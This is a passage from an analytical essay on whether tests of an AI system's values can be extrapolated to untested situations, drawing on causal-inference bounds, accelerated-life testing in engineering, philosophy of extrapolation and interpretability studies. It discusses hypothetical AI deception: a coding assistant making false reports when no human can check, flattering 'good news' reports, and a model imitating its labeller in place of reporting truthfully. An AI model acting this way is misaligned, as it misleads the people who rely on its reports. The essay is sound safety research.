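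A model that also passes tests on shifted data has presumably learned a better solution, but *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that there is no reason in principle why a model that copes with one kind of shift should cope with another. The study followed models through a single round of further training and measured whether performance on different shifted test sets rose and fell together, after removing the part that performance on familiar data explained. It found no simple rule for when success on one set carried over to another. Passing several kinds of shift is better evidence than passing one, but the evidence is weaker for a kind that nobody has tested.

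### Predicting choices under a new condition

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an ideal observer with unlimited records of a system's behaviour could infer about its choices under a new condition. They assume the system chooses whatever it expects to have the best outcome.

Bellot and colleagues describe the system's beliefs with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and a function for each that determines its value from the variables that cause it and from unobserved influences. Such a model can represent what would happen if someone fixed one variable from outside, say by giving a drug that sets every patient's blood pressure to a target level. The researchers assume only that the system behaves as if it contained these functions, so their results apply whatever its internal design.

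A system is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the consequences of each decision there are correct. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V is the set of all variables, P̂ is the system's belief and P is the true probability. Grounding is a generous assumption because it roughly amounts to complete mastery of the training environment.

The system is weakly predictable under a new condition if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative under every internal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability is already a useful guarantee if the decision ruled out is the unsafe one.

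Their Theorem 1 states exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Let Y be the outcome that the system tries to maximise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let z be a condition that someone will now impose on every case. P_d(z) is how often z already held in the data under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average outcome in those cases. If the system has no further information about the individual case, the observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

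E_d[Y | z] × P_d(z) − ( E_d*[Y | z] × P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z) ) > 0.

The expression before the minus sign is the lowest value d could have. It counts the good outcomes observed where z already held, as if d would fail in all other cases once z applied to them. The bracket is the highest value d* could have, which it would reach if d* succeeded in all those other cases. If the lowest value for d is still above the highest value for d*, the system won't choose d*.

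When the system has further information c about the case, such as a patient's age, we replace P(z) with P(c, z) in the two products and E[Y | z] with E[Y | c, z]. We then divide each side of the comparison by its own value of P(c, z) + 1 − P(z).

The "only if" part matters more for projection. Whenever no alternative passes the test, Bellot and colleagues can construct two internal models that fit all the data perfectly but rank the decisions in opposite orders. More data from the same environment would not help an observer choose between them.

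### The medical example

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to get the best outcome for its patients. Patients belong to five equally common types, and nobody can observe a patient's type. Types 1 and 4 naturally have blood pressure at some target level, so 40% of patients do. The AI knows precisely how often each treatment works at each blood pressure.

Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the target level. The table shows which types would have a good outcome in the original data, and what two possible internal models imply once everyone takes the second drug.

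| Patient type | At target in the data? | Original data: A / B | Internal model 1, with drug: A / B | Internal model 2, with drug: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | No | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | No | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | Yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | No | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| **Good outcomes** | **40% at target** | **40% / 60%** | **20% / 80%** | **80% / 40%** |

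Both internal models reproduce the original data exactly, and both imply that B is the better treatment in that data. The drug doesn't change the blood pressure of types 1 and 4, so their outcomes stay the same. The models differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug would change. An AI with model 1 would prescribe B to patients on the drug, and one with model 2 would prescribe A. Before the change, no test could have told the two AIs apart. They have the same goal and differ only in their beliefs about something that has never happened.

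The preference gap is the value that the AI expects from B minus the value that it expects from A. In the data, B always worked for patients at the target level and A worked for half of them. Theorem 1 therefore gives a lowest possible gap of

1.0 × 0.4 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6) = −0.4.

Swapping the treatments shows that B can beat A by at most 0.8. Any lead for B from −0.4 to 0.8 fits the data. Since that lead could be positive or negative, an observer can't tell which treatment is better.

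We can write this range in a simpler form. Since the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, P(z) is the same for A and B, and the limits on the gap are

P(z) × (E_B[Y | z] − E_A[Y | z]) ± (1 − P(z)).

The interval is centred on the observed difference between the treatments, scaled down by P(z), and its width is 2(1 − P(z)). With P(z) = 0.4, this is 0.2 ± 0.6, which has a width of 1.2. If we keep the observed success rates at 100% for B and 50% for A wherever the condition occurs, the range depends on P(z) as follows:

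| How often the new condition occurred in the data | Possible preference gap | Can the observer rule out A? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −1 to 1 | No |
| 10% of cases | −0.85 to 0.95 | No |
| 40% | −0.4 to 0.8 | No |
| 70% | 0.05 to 0.65 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.35 to 0.55 | Yes |

If the condition never occurred, the gap could be anything. The interval excludes zero only if the absolute observed difference is larger than (1 − P(z)) / P(z). Since that difference can't exceed 1, the new condition must have held in more than half of the data before the observer can rule out either treatment.

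This is a problem for projecting a curve to the target situations. Suppose the new condition is that no human can check the coding assistant's work. That condition never holds in tests with a human judge, so P(z) = 0. The assistant could then be perfectly honest in every test and still have an internal model in which false reports do better once nobody can check them.

However, the interval covers everything that is possible, however unlikely. It allows for internal models in which the drug reverses the effect of a treatment for everyone whose blood pressure it changes, and a doctor might consider most of these far-fetched. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge a possible limitation, which is that their bounds cover every compatible model without giving any of them a probability. We could make a narrower prediction if we had good reason to think that training tends to produce some internal models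 and not others. That reason would have to come from knowledge of how networks learn or from looking inside this one, because the behavioural data fit all the compatible models equally well.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the system is grounded, that it always chooses the best option by its own lights, and that the observer knows what it is trying to achieve. None of these is exactly true of a language model. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example under weaker versions:

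| Assumption about the medical AI | Possible preference gap |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Its beliefs about the data may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| Its goal only resembles the measured outcome | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Its goal has no known relation to the measured outcome | −1 to 1 |

The 0.1 in the second row is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the believed and true probability of any event. In the third row, the AI maximises its own idea of health, which agrees with the medical measurement in at least 90% of the cases that are good by that measurement. Small departures from grounding and from the known goal therefore widen the interval only moderately.

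Imperfect choice has a similar effect. Suppose the system reliably picks the better option only when it is better by more than some margin λ. An observer can then rule out a decision only if the whole interval lies above λ. In the earlier table, the gap was at least 0.05 when the new condition occurred in 70% of cases, which was enough to rule out A but would not be if λ were 0.1.

Some systems may not fit the framework. A developer might train a model never to take certain harmful actions, however good the expected outcome, and Bellot and colleagues note that this would change which predictions are possible. Their results also assume unlimited data and no feedback loops between variables, and they require the data to include every decision. For the coding assistant, a record with no false reports would not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because an observer would also need to see what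 followed when the assistant made them.

The assumption that we know the system's goal is the hardest to defend, since its goal or values are usually what we are trying to find out. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider training situations in which two goals lead to the same best behaviour, but to different best behaviour elsewhere. If a training method may produce any system that performs perfectly in training, goal misgeneralisation is possible, and good test results from the training situations can't rule it out.

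They apply the argument to honesty with the example of an AI that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would think of it. The two policies give identical answers until the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Their value-robustness curves for honesty would look the same over the range that the engineer can judge reliably, but might separate where the engineer's judgement fails.

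The theorem shows that such training may produce the imitator of the engineer, but it doesn't give a probability. It also applies only to methods that don't distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training, so it wouldn't cover a method that examined systems' internals and selected for honest ones. Still, it implies that an observer who doesn't know a system's goal or beliefs can't rely on asking the system about them, because answers that were always right in training don't guarantee honest answers to questions that nobody can check.

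### What would narrow the interval

Knowing exactly what will change is essential. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, the gap could be anything from −1 to 1, however much earlier data there is. Partial information helps a little. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have the blood pressure that 40% had before, and nobody knows why. For patients with that blood pressure, the gap is then at least −0.55 but could still be as high as 1.

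Testing in more environments also helps, and it never loosens the bounds. In an invented example, a projection for the coding assistant involves two new conditions, very long tasks and users who can't check the work. Each holds in 10% of the tests, independently of the other, so both hold in 1%, and the bounds on the gap are ±0.99 around the centre. If evaluators run new tests in which every task is very long and 10% of users can't check the work, the bounds tighten to ±0.9. To tighten them much further, evaluators would have to make the second condition common as well, which amounts to testing the target situation directly.

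Knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the interval far more. In the medical example, a patient's hidden type affects both blood pressure and how well each treatment works, so the results for patients who were already at the target level reveal little about the others. If nothing hidden affected both in the AI's internal model, the success rates at the target level, 100% for B and 50% for A, would apply to everyone who takes the second drug. The gap would then be exactly 0.5, and the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues find that the interval still becomes strictly narrower under a weaker assumption, in which the hidden influences disappear only after accounting for some other measured variable.

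The added invariance assumption is that the relation between blood pressure, treatment and outcome stays the same whether the blood pressure arose naturally or a drug produced it. A 40% sample is enough to predict the choice with this assumption, but leaves both choices open without it. The assumption has to be about the AI's internal model. A doctor who knew that the relation held in real patients would still need to know whether the AI's decisions depended on it, and test results can't show this because they are the same for both internal models in the table.

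## When engineers and biologists accept extrapolation

Engineers and biologists have long had to decide when they can assume that a causal relation will stay the same under new conditions. Engineers predict how long a part will last in normal use from a few months of testing in harsher conditions, and biologists predict effects on people from experiments on animals. Both reject many such predictions, and their reasons suggest a standard for extrapolating value-robustness curves.

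### Predicting years from months

A communications satellite may need parts that work for 10 to 15 years, while its builders have only eight months to test them. Hardly any good part would fail in that time under normal conditions, so engineers run accelerated tests, in which they raise the temperature, voltage or humidity to make parts fail sooner. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes one test in which none of 30 electronic devices failed at their normal operating temperature of 10°C, but 14 of 15 failed at 80°C. Engineers then use a mathematical model to predict the part's life under normal conditions.

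A physical model comes from knowledge of the process that causes the failure. That process may be a complicated series of chemical reactions, but sometimes one slow step controls its speed, and a good model of this rate-limiting step can be enough for extrapolation. An empirical model is a curve that engineers choose because it fits the data. Escobar and Meeker accept that long experience with the same stress and type of failure can justify extending such a curve. Without that experience, a curve that fits the test data excellently may still give nonsensical predictions outside their range.

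The most common model for temperature is the Arrhenius relationship. Svante Arrhenius found it by observation in the late 1800s, and Henry Eyring later provided a physical theory for a closely related formula. Molecules need a minimum energy to react, called the activation energy Ea, and more of them have it at higher temperatures. The acceleration factor is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents:

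AF = exp[(Ea / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

T_use and T_test are temperatures in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and k is Boltzmann's constant, so 1/k is 11,605 when Ea is in electronvolts (eV). The higher the activation energy, the more a reaction speeds up with heat. For a glued power component meant for use at 50°C and tested at 120°C, Escobar and Meeker calculate an acceleration factor of 12.9 if Ea is 0.4 eV and 46.4 if it is 0.6 eV. An engineer who knows only that Ea lies in this range can't predict the component's life to within a factor of three.

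### A failure hidden by a faster one

The prediction can be much further off if a part can fail in more than one way. Consider an invented component with two failure modes. Failure A has an activation energy of 1.0 eV and a median life of 1,000 hours at 120°C, meaning that half of the components would fail from it by then. Failure B has an activation energy of 0.3 eV and would take 20,000 hours at the same temperature. The Arrhenius formula gives these median lives at other temperatures:

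| Temperature | Failure A alone | Failure B alone | Usually strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120°C | 1,000 hours | 20,000 hours | A |
| 100°C | 4,900 hours | 32,000 hours | A |
| 80°C | 28,000 hours | 55,000 hours | A |
| 60°C | 200,000 hours | 99,000 hours | B |
| 40°C | 1,900,000 hours | 190,000 hours | B |

An engineer who tests at 120°C and 100°C will see almost nothing but failure A. The results will fit the Arrhenius formula very well and predict a median life at 40°C of about 1.9 million hours, or 215 years. In use, half of the components will fail from B within about 190,000 hours, or 22 years. The prediction is ten times too long, even though the model of failure A is exactly right. Failure B can occur at every temperature, but in the hot tests A nearly always destroys the component first. B becomes the faster failure below about 70°C. At that temperature each failure has a median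 life of about 72,000 hours, so observing the change would take roughly eight years.

Celina, Gillen and Assink (2005), in *Accelerated aging and lifetime prediction*, reviewed published data on polypropylene, a common plastic whose dominant breakdown process changes with temperature. Above about 83°C, the dominant process has an activation energy of 1.1 to 1.6 eV, compared with only 0.4 to 0.5 eV below that temperature. They recommend measuring activation energies at the lowest possible temperature instead of assuming that the straight line from higher temperatures continues.

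One cause of value failure could hide another in the same way. Imagine that a coding assistant makes false reports in 5% of tasks because it loses track of its work, and in another 0.5% because users seem to prefer good news. If its successor loses track a tenth as often but the second cause is unchanged, the total falls from 5.5% to 1.0%. Another drop of the same proportion would give about 0.2% for the next model. But if only the first cause became ten times rarer again, the true rate would be 0.55%, and nearly all of it would come from the cause that evaluators had hardly noticed.

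### How a good fit can mislead

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at two levels of current and six temperatures. A new failure mode appeared at the harshest combination, and engineers who at first included those results estimated physically impossible lifetimes for normal use. In a related analysis, adding a term to the model improved the fit at high temperatures and currents, but the model then predicted that the diodes would fail sooner in normal use than in the harsh test.

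The choice of scale can also greatly change an extrapolation. In a fatigue test of springs, engineers wanted to know how many cycles it would take for 10% of the springs to fail. Their model predicted 900 million cycles with the spring's stroke length on a logarithmic scale and 84 million with it on a linear scale. The logarithmic scale fit the data better, but the engineers couldn't rule out the linear one. They also preferred the logarithmic scale because of their experience with the same failure mode in similar materials, although designing for the lower figure would have been more cautious.

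The coding assistant from the first section has the same problem, because its honesty falls in a straight line only when task length is plotted on a logarithmic scale. With 100 tasks at each length, its results are also compatible with a straight line through the last two points when length is plotted on a linear scale. For tasks of about 18 working weeks, the linear-scale line gives 0% honesty and the logarithmic one gives 91%.

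### What engineers require

Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that an accelerated test must produce the same failure mode as normal use. They warn that the test data usually reveal only the most serious errors in a model, and typically nothing about errors close to normal conditions. The justification for extrapolating therefore has to come from elsewhere, preferably from detailed physical or chemical knowledge of how the stress affects the failure. They cite Evans, who argued that the lack of another quick way to get an answer doesn't justify relying on an accelerated test. Evans thought acceleration factors of 10 were reasonable and much larger ones were mostly "figments of the imagination". The factor for failure A in the invented example was about 1,900.

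In practice, engineers are less strict than Evans. *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies* (Jacobson and Celina, 2026) reviews how nuclear power plants test the plastics and rubbers in cables and seals, some of which may have to last 80 years. Swedish plants allow factors of up to 250. Jacobson and Celina suggest no more than 100 when reliability matters more, and the scientists they consulted preferred separate limits for each material to a general one. A plant may still accept a supplier's result that used a higher factor if an engineering review shows that the same ageing process dominates at the test temperature and in service.

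The review advises against extrapolating across a transition, such as a melting point, unless engineers understand the material very well, because different reactions may dominate on the other side. It also reports that changing one additive can turn a straight Arrhenius line into a curved one. Engineers therefore can't assume that a new formulation will age like a similar one they have tested. Successor projections in AI call for similar caution, since a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways.

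Some experts recommend measuring oxygen consumption to check how a plastic ages at temperatures where nothing has failed yet. Plastics consume small amounts of oxygen as they age, and sensitive instruments can detect this even near room temperature. Engineers first confirm at high temperatures that oxygen consumption and loss of strength have the same activation energy. Measurements at low temperatures can then show whether the activation energy of oxygen consumption changes there. But Jacobson and Celina caution that oxidation and loss of strength are different stages of ageing, and no general formula converts one into the other. A model's activations might similarly provide evidence in situations where nobody can judge its actions, but only if researchers have already established how those activations affect its behaviour.

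How much evidence engineers need depends on what would happen if the part failed. Jacobson and Celina consider a single test at one temperature adequate for a cheap part that is easy to replace. If failure would have severe consequences, they call for extensive ageing studies, and possibly monitoring or scheduled replacement.

### The extrapolator's circle

Engineers can examine parts that have aged in real use. A biologist who wants to know whether a substance causes cancer can't deliberately expose people to it, and an experiment on animals is useful only if the animals resemble people in the relevant ways. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about this difficulty by the philosopher Daniel Steel. Steel calls the problem the extrapolator's circle. To show that a substance acts through the same mechanism in rats and people, a researcher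 seems to need to know the whole mechanism in people, but a researcher who knew that would already know whether the substance causes cancer in people and wouldn't need the rats.

His way out is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism step by step in the animal, then compare it with the human one only where a difference is likely and would affect the result. A late stage that the whole effect has to pass through is especially informative. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates this with a chain from exposure C to cancer Y:

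C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y.

If exposure changes E in people as it does in the animal, then no difference at X, A, Z or B has blocked the effect, and researchers don't need to examine those stages separately. They still need some reason to think that the last step, from E to Y, is the same in both.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds that spoil food. People exposed to it had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Aflatoxin caused cancer in rats but not in mice, so it was unclear which animal was the better model for humans. Rats are much more closely related to mice than to people, so overall similarity did little to settle the question.

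The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. The first was similar in mice, rats and people, though faster in mice. In the second, mice detoxified the resulting substance very effectively, while rats and people did not. In rat livers, the substance attached to DNA, and the affected cells had unusually many mutations of one type. It caused the same type of mutation in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers concluded that rats were a better model for people than mice were, although they had not traced the whole process in a living person.

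Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that Steel's argument requires a mechanism without conflicting influences, in which no path from the cause reduces an effect that another path increases. Even then, the argument shows only that the substance raises the risk for at least some people. Khosrowi (2021) notes in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* that predicting the size of an effect takes much stronger assumptions, including about how strong each causal relation is in the new population. For the coding assistant, this kind of comparison might support the claim that a certain internal variable still favours honesty in year-long tasks, but it wouldn't support a figure of 90%.

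### Targets that nobody has observed

Khosrowi (2019) objects that comparative process tracing often requires knowledge of the target that nobody has. Researchers studying aflatoxin were looking for the cause of cancers that had already developed in people exposed to it, whereas policymakers usually want to predict the effect of a programme that nobody has yet tried in the place concerned.

Khosrowi's example is a programme that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets reduced malaria in one region because people installed them properly, but people in another region might use them as fishing nets. If nobody in the second region has ever received a net, none are installed there, so researchers can't tell from existing data whether handing out nets would lead people to install them or whether installed nets would prevent malaria. Handing out nets to learn this would mean running the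 programme, and researchers could then measure its effect directly instead of extrapolating.

Researchers can respond by studying parts of the mechanism separately. They could catch mosquitoes in the new region and test whether the insecticide kills them. They could also ask residents, or experts who know the region, what people would do with free nets. Khosrowi recognises that people may be overconfident about their own behaviour or have reasons to mislead, and recommends comparing several sources. This evidence alone is unlikely to give the size of the effect, but it can support the assumption that the mechanism is similar enough in both regions to base a calculation on the first.

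Projecting a value-robustness curve to the target situations resembles the bed-net case because there is no record of how the system behaves in them. Evaluators could still test parts of the mechanism, such as whether the coding assistant registers a failed step when the surrounding work is too complicated for a person to follow. The assistant's answers about what it would do are weaker evidence, given Friedl and colleagues' result about questions that nobody can check. But AI researchers have an advantage over policymakers because they can run the same model repeatedly and change its activations to test whether a causal relation holds on new inputs.

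In the 2021 paper, Khosrowi treats the circle as a matter of degree and separates it from the problem that the necessary evidence may be too costly or impossible to obtain. The second problem is the serious one for someone assessing an AI system, because if they had evidence about the target situations good enough to make the original curve redundant, they would simply use it.

### Interventions that change the structure

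An intervention may also change a mechanism that was the same at first. Steel calls such interventions structure-altering. Trott recounts Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone benefited, including poor villagers who worked in the fields for wages. But with two crops a year, each harvest had to be quick, and landowners found it better to rent harvesting machines than to hire workers. Wages suffered, and so did the feasts, bonuses and lenient tenancy agreements that wealthy farmers had used to secure reliable workers. A correct account of the village economy before the project would have given the wrong prediction, because the project changed how that economy worked.

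Russo connects this idea to a well-known criticism in economics, that a model can forecast well in the short term but fail to predict a new policy's effects because people change how they make decisions in response to it.

Deploying an AI system could have similar effects. If a company gives the coding assistant year-long projects, its staff may stop checking the work, and other programs may come to depend on it. The assistant would then face situations that its earlier actions helped create. If developers also train it further on records of its work, its mechanism may change, and a projection for the original model may no longer apply.

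### Conditions for extending a value-robustness curve

The practices of these two fields suggest four conditions:

1. Evaluators know the failure modes that matter, including any that a more common failure could hide in the tests.
2. They have a causal model of the failure mode that will dominate in the target situations, which may not be the one that dominates in the tests.
3. The same mechanism produces the valued behaviour at both ends of the projection, with no transition in between at which another takes over.
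4. Researchers have checked the points where the mechanism is most likely to differ, including differences that deployment itself would create.

Evaluators will rarely meet all four completely. How close they need to come depends on the consequences of being wrong, as it does for parts in a nuclear plant. A company might accept some doubt about an assistant whose work people can easily correct, but not about a system whose mistakes would be irreversible.

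Even these conditions are harder to meet for values than for machine parts, because the projections run in opposite directions. Life tests usually extrapolate from harsh conditions to mild ones. Heat can cause failures that would never happen in normal use, but engineers who recognise them can leave them out of the analysis, as they eventually did with the diodes. Failure B was unexpected under mild conditions, but the process that caused it was already under way in the hot tests. Value-robustness projections extrapolate from familiar situations to strange ones, where new failure modes are more likely. Some may depend on abilities or opportunities that the system never had during testing, so even a very careful study of the tested range would not reveal them.

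Engineers sometimes push products far beyond normal conditions to find and fix their weaknesses. Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky to use the results to predict how long a product will last in normal use, because engineers change the product in response to them. The same caution applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model misbehave. Red-teaming can reveal unknown failure modes, which helps with the first condition, but the failure rate it produces isn't a point on the curve for ordinary use.

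For some kinds of shift, evaluators could extrapolate in the same direction as engineers, by testing under harsher conditions than the system will meet in use. They might put the coding assistant under more pressure to claim success than any customer would. But pressure that is too extreme may trigger a different response, as perhaps happened when GPT-4o became less deceptive at the pressure level labelled "critical" in *LH-Deception*. Evaluators can't do this for difficulty, because nobody can stage tasks harder than the superhuman ones the curve would extend to.

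## Finding the mechanism behind valued behaviour

Researchers have to find the mechanism behind good behaviour before anyone can judge whether that mechanism will hold in new situations. They can already do this for some simple tasks with known right answers. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) used mechanisms found on familiar inputs to predict when a model would be right on unfamiliar ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann et al., 2025) also predicted behaviour from model internals, but some of the patterns it relied on didn't cause the behaviour. The two studies therefore support different answers to whether a projection needs causal variables or only reliable correlates.

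### Locating a causal variable

A neural network is a causal model, since each activation depends on earlier ones, but it has too many variables for anyone to follow. Researchers therefore look for a causal abstraction, a much smaller causal model whose variables correspond to parts of the network and have the same effects.

In one task, Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, whether an item's price falls within a range, for example "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $3." The process has four steps.

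The first is to propose a high-level model. Here the model has two intermediate variables, P and Q. P is whether the price is above the lower bound, and Q is whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes only if both are true. Huang and colleagues took this model and those for their other tasks from earlier research.

The second is to work out what the high-level model predicts for an interchange intervention. In this invented example, both questions use the range from $5 to $10:

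| Input | P: above $5? | Q: below $10? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item costs $3 | False | True | No |
| Item costs $15 | True | False | No |
| Item costs $3, with P copied from the $15 question | True | True | Yes |

The correct answer to both original questions is no. If the network computes P and Q separately, copying P alone should change its answer to yes. Copying a representation of the final answer would leave the answer at no.

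The third step is to find P in the network. A variable is rarely stored in a single activation, so the researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a small set of directions in the activations. Let r be the list of activations at one layer and one piece of text, and let W be a matrix whose rows are the directions. The search replaces only the part of r that lies along those directions:

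r(new) = r(base) − WᵀW r(base) + WᵀW r(source).

The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts W until the network's answers after the swap match the high-level model's predictions as closely as possible. Huang and colleagues trained W on 10,000 pairs of questions that the network had answered correctly.

The last step is to score the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts. For price tags, the best locations were at the whole-number part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for P and layers 11 to 12 for Q. The network also seemed to take a shortcut that isn't in the high-level model, answering no without checking the upper bound if the price was below the lower one.

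A high score can still mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often produce activations unlike any the network has in normal use. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate hidden pathways, so the intervention gives the predicted answer through a process the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that measuring how unusual the activations are can't distinguish the two cases, because the activations are unusual in both. Researchers therefore need evidence that the network uses the variable when nobody intervenes.

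### Predicting which answers are right

Huang and colleagues tested their mechanisms by using them to predict the model's mistakes. In addition to the price-tag task, they gave the model four others: naming the person who receives an object in a short story, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. They understood the mechanisms well for the price-tag and story tasks, but only partly for the other three.

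Each task had an in-distribution version and two shifted versions. The shifted versions changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency sign, wording or language, and the researchers chose changes that made the model less accurate.

They compared four ways of predicting whether an answer was right. Confidence scores use the probabilities the model gave to its own words. An ordinary probe learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations, usually at the end of the prompt. Value probing, which has nothing to do with moral values, trains a classifier to read a causal variable, such as the country, and treats a confident reading as a sign that the answer is right.

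Counterfactual simulation reruns the interchange intervention. Suppose the model says that a city is in Japan. The researchers copy the country variable from that question into k other questions that the model is known to answer correctly. If those questions now produce "Japan" too, the answer probably came through the usual mechanism:

score(x) = the share of the k questions whose answer, after the swap, matches what the high-level model predicts from the answer to x.

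The method doesn't use the right answer to x, so it assumes that answers produced by the usual mechanism are generally right. If the model has learned the wrong country for a city, the wrong answer could come through the usual mechanism and get a high score.

The measure of success is AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table covers seven of the ten shifts, with the best of four versions of the confidence score in each row:

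| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price tags, new currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Story, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Countries, new language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Countries, new examples in prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
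| Exam, distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, new wording | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The difference was much smaller on familiar inputs. On familiar price tags, the ordinary probe did better, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.91, but its AUC fell to 0.63 when the currency symbol changed. It had apparently learned signs of correctness that depended on the format. The probe's location also mattered. On the story with Chinese names, probes trained in the same way had an AUC of 0.81 when reading the causal variable and 0.61 when reading the end of the prompt.

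The advantage was small or absent where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On the exam questions, confidence was slightly better in-distribution (0.81 against 0.79). Huang and colleagues suggest this is because subjects as different as law and algebra share only the multiple-choice format, so their high-level model describes how the network picks an option but not how it works out the answer. With longer Harry Potter passages, confidence was clearly better. Value probing did poorly on several tasks and had an AUC of only 0.60 for countries even without a shift.

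One experiment comes close to measuring a curve. Each prompt contained two example cities from a single country, followed by a question about a city elsewhere. The model's accuracy was 89% when the examples came from Vietnam, 82% for Zimbabwe and 72% for Suriname. As accuracy fell, the AUC of the best confidence score dropped from 0.93 to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

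This is the best evidence so far that knowing a mechanism helps under shift, but it isn't yet a projection. AUC measures how well a method ranks answers, not how many are right, and the tests contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The method could have a perfect AUC whether the model was right 95% or 20% of the time. It also has to run the model on every new input, so it could flag doubtful answers in the target situations but couldn't predict how common they would be.

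Having a causal effect doesn't make a variable a good predictor either. Some representations in early layers had strong effects but were poor predictors of whether the model's final answer was right, probably because the model computed them properly even when that answer was wrong. Steel's advice to compare the late stages of a mechanism seems to apply to networks as well.

### Predicting which rule a model learned

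Li and colleagues made their predictions without running the models on any shifted inputs. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule, and the training data contained no such strings.

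The networks had one to three layers and differed in width, random starting weights, data order, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that the two rules classify differently.

The networks tended to group around distinct rules instead of spreading evenly between them. Sixty-six followed the counting rule on every string, and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of strings. But only 53% of the networks settled stably on one of these two rules, and those with three layers varied widely.

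Another 18 networks unexpectedly called a string valid if it began with an opening bracket and invalid if it began with a closing one. They can't have used this first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because it would have been right only about 75% of the time. Li and colleagues think the rule comes from a leftover circuit that the network needed early in training and later learned to suppress, but only on familiar data. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded circuits. Many other one-layer networks also seemed to go through a first-symbol phase during training. The researchers didn't locate the circuit, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Still, the behaviour shows that a failure mode can have no visible effect in the tested range yet determine nearly every answer outside it.

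To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between pieces of text. Each head gives every piece a weight that sets how much it contributes. In some networks, a head's weights separated positions where the string up to that point had more closing brackets than opening ones from other positions. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

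Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the shifted strings. Of the networks that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head. The others may apply the rule without one, since earlier work showed that almost uniform attention can also handle nested brackets.

They repeated the study with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Both rules gave the same results in training. Of the networks with a head focused on the main verb's auxiliary, 76% mostly used the correct rule, and 85% of the networks that used the correct rule had such a head.

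### Patterns that work against the rule they predict

A natural explanation is that the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation, disabling part of a network to see what changes. They forced every head to weight all earlier positions equally, then compared networks with two types of hierarchical head.

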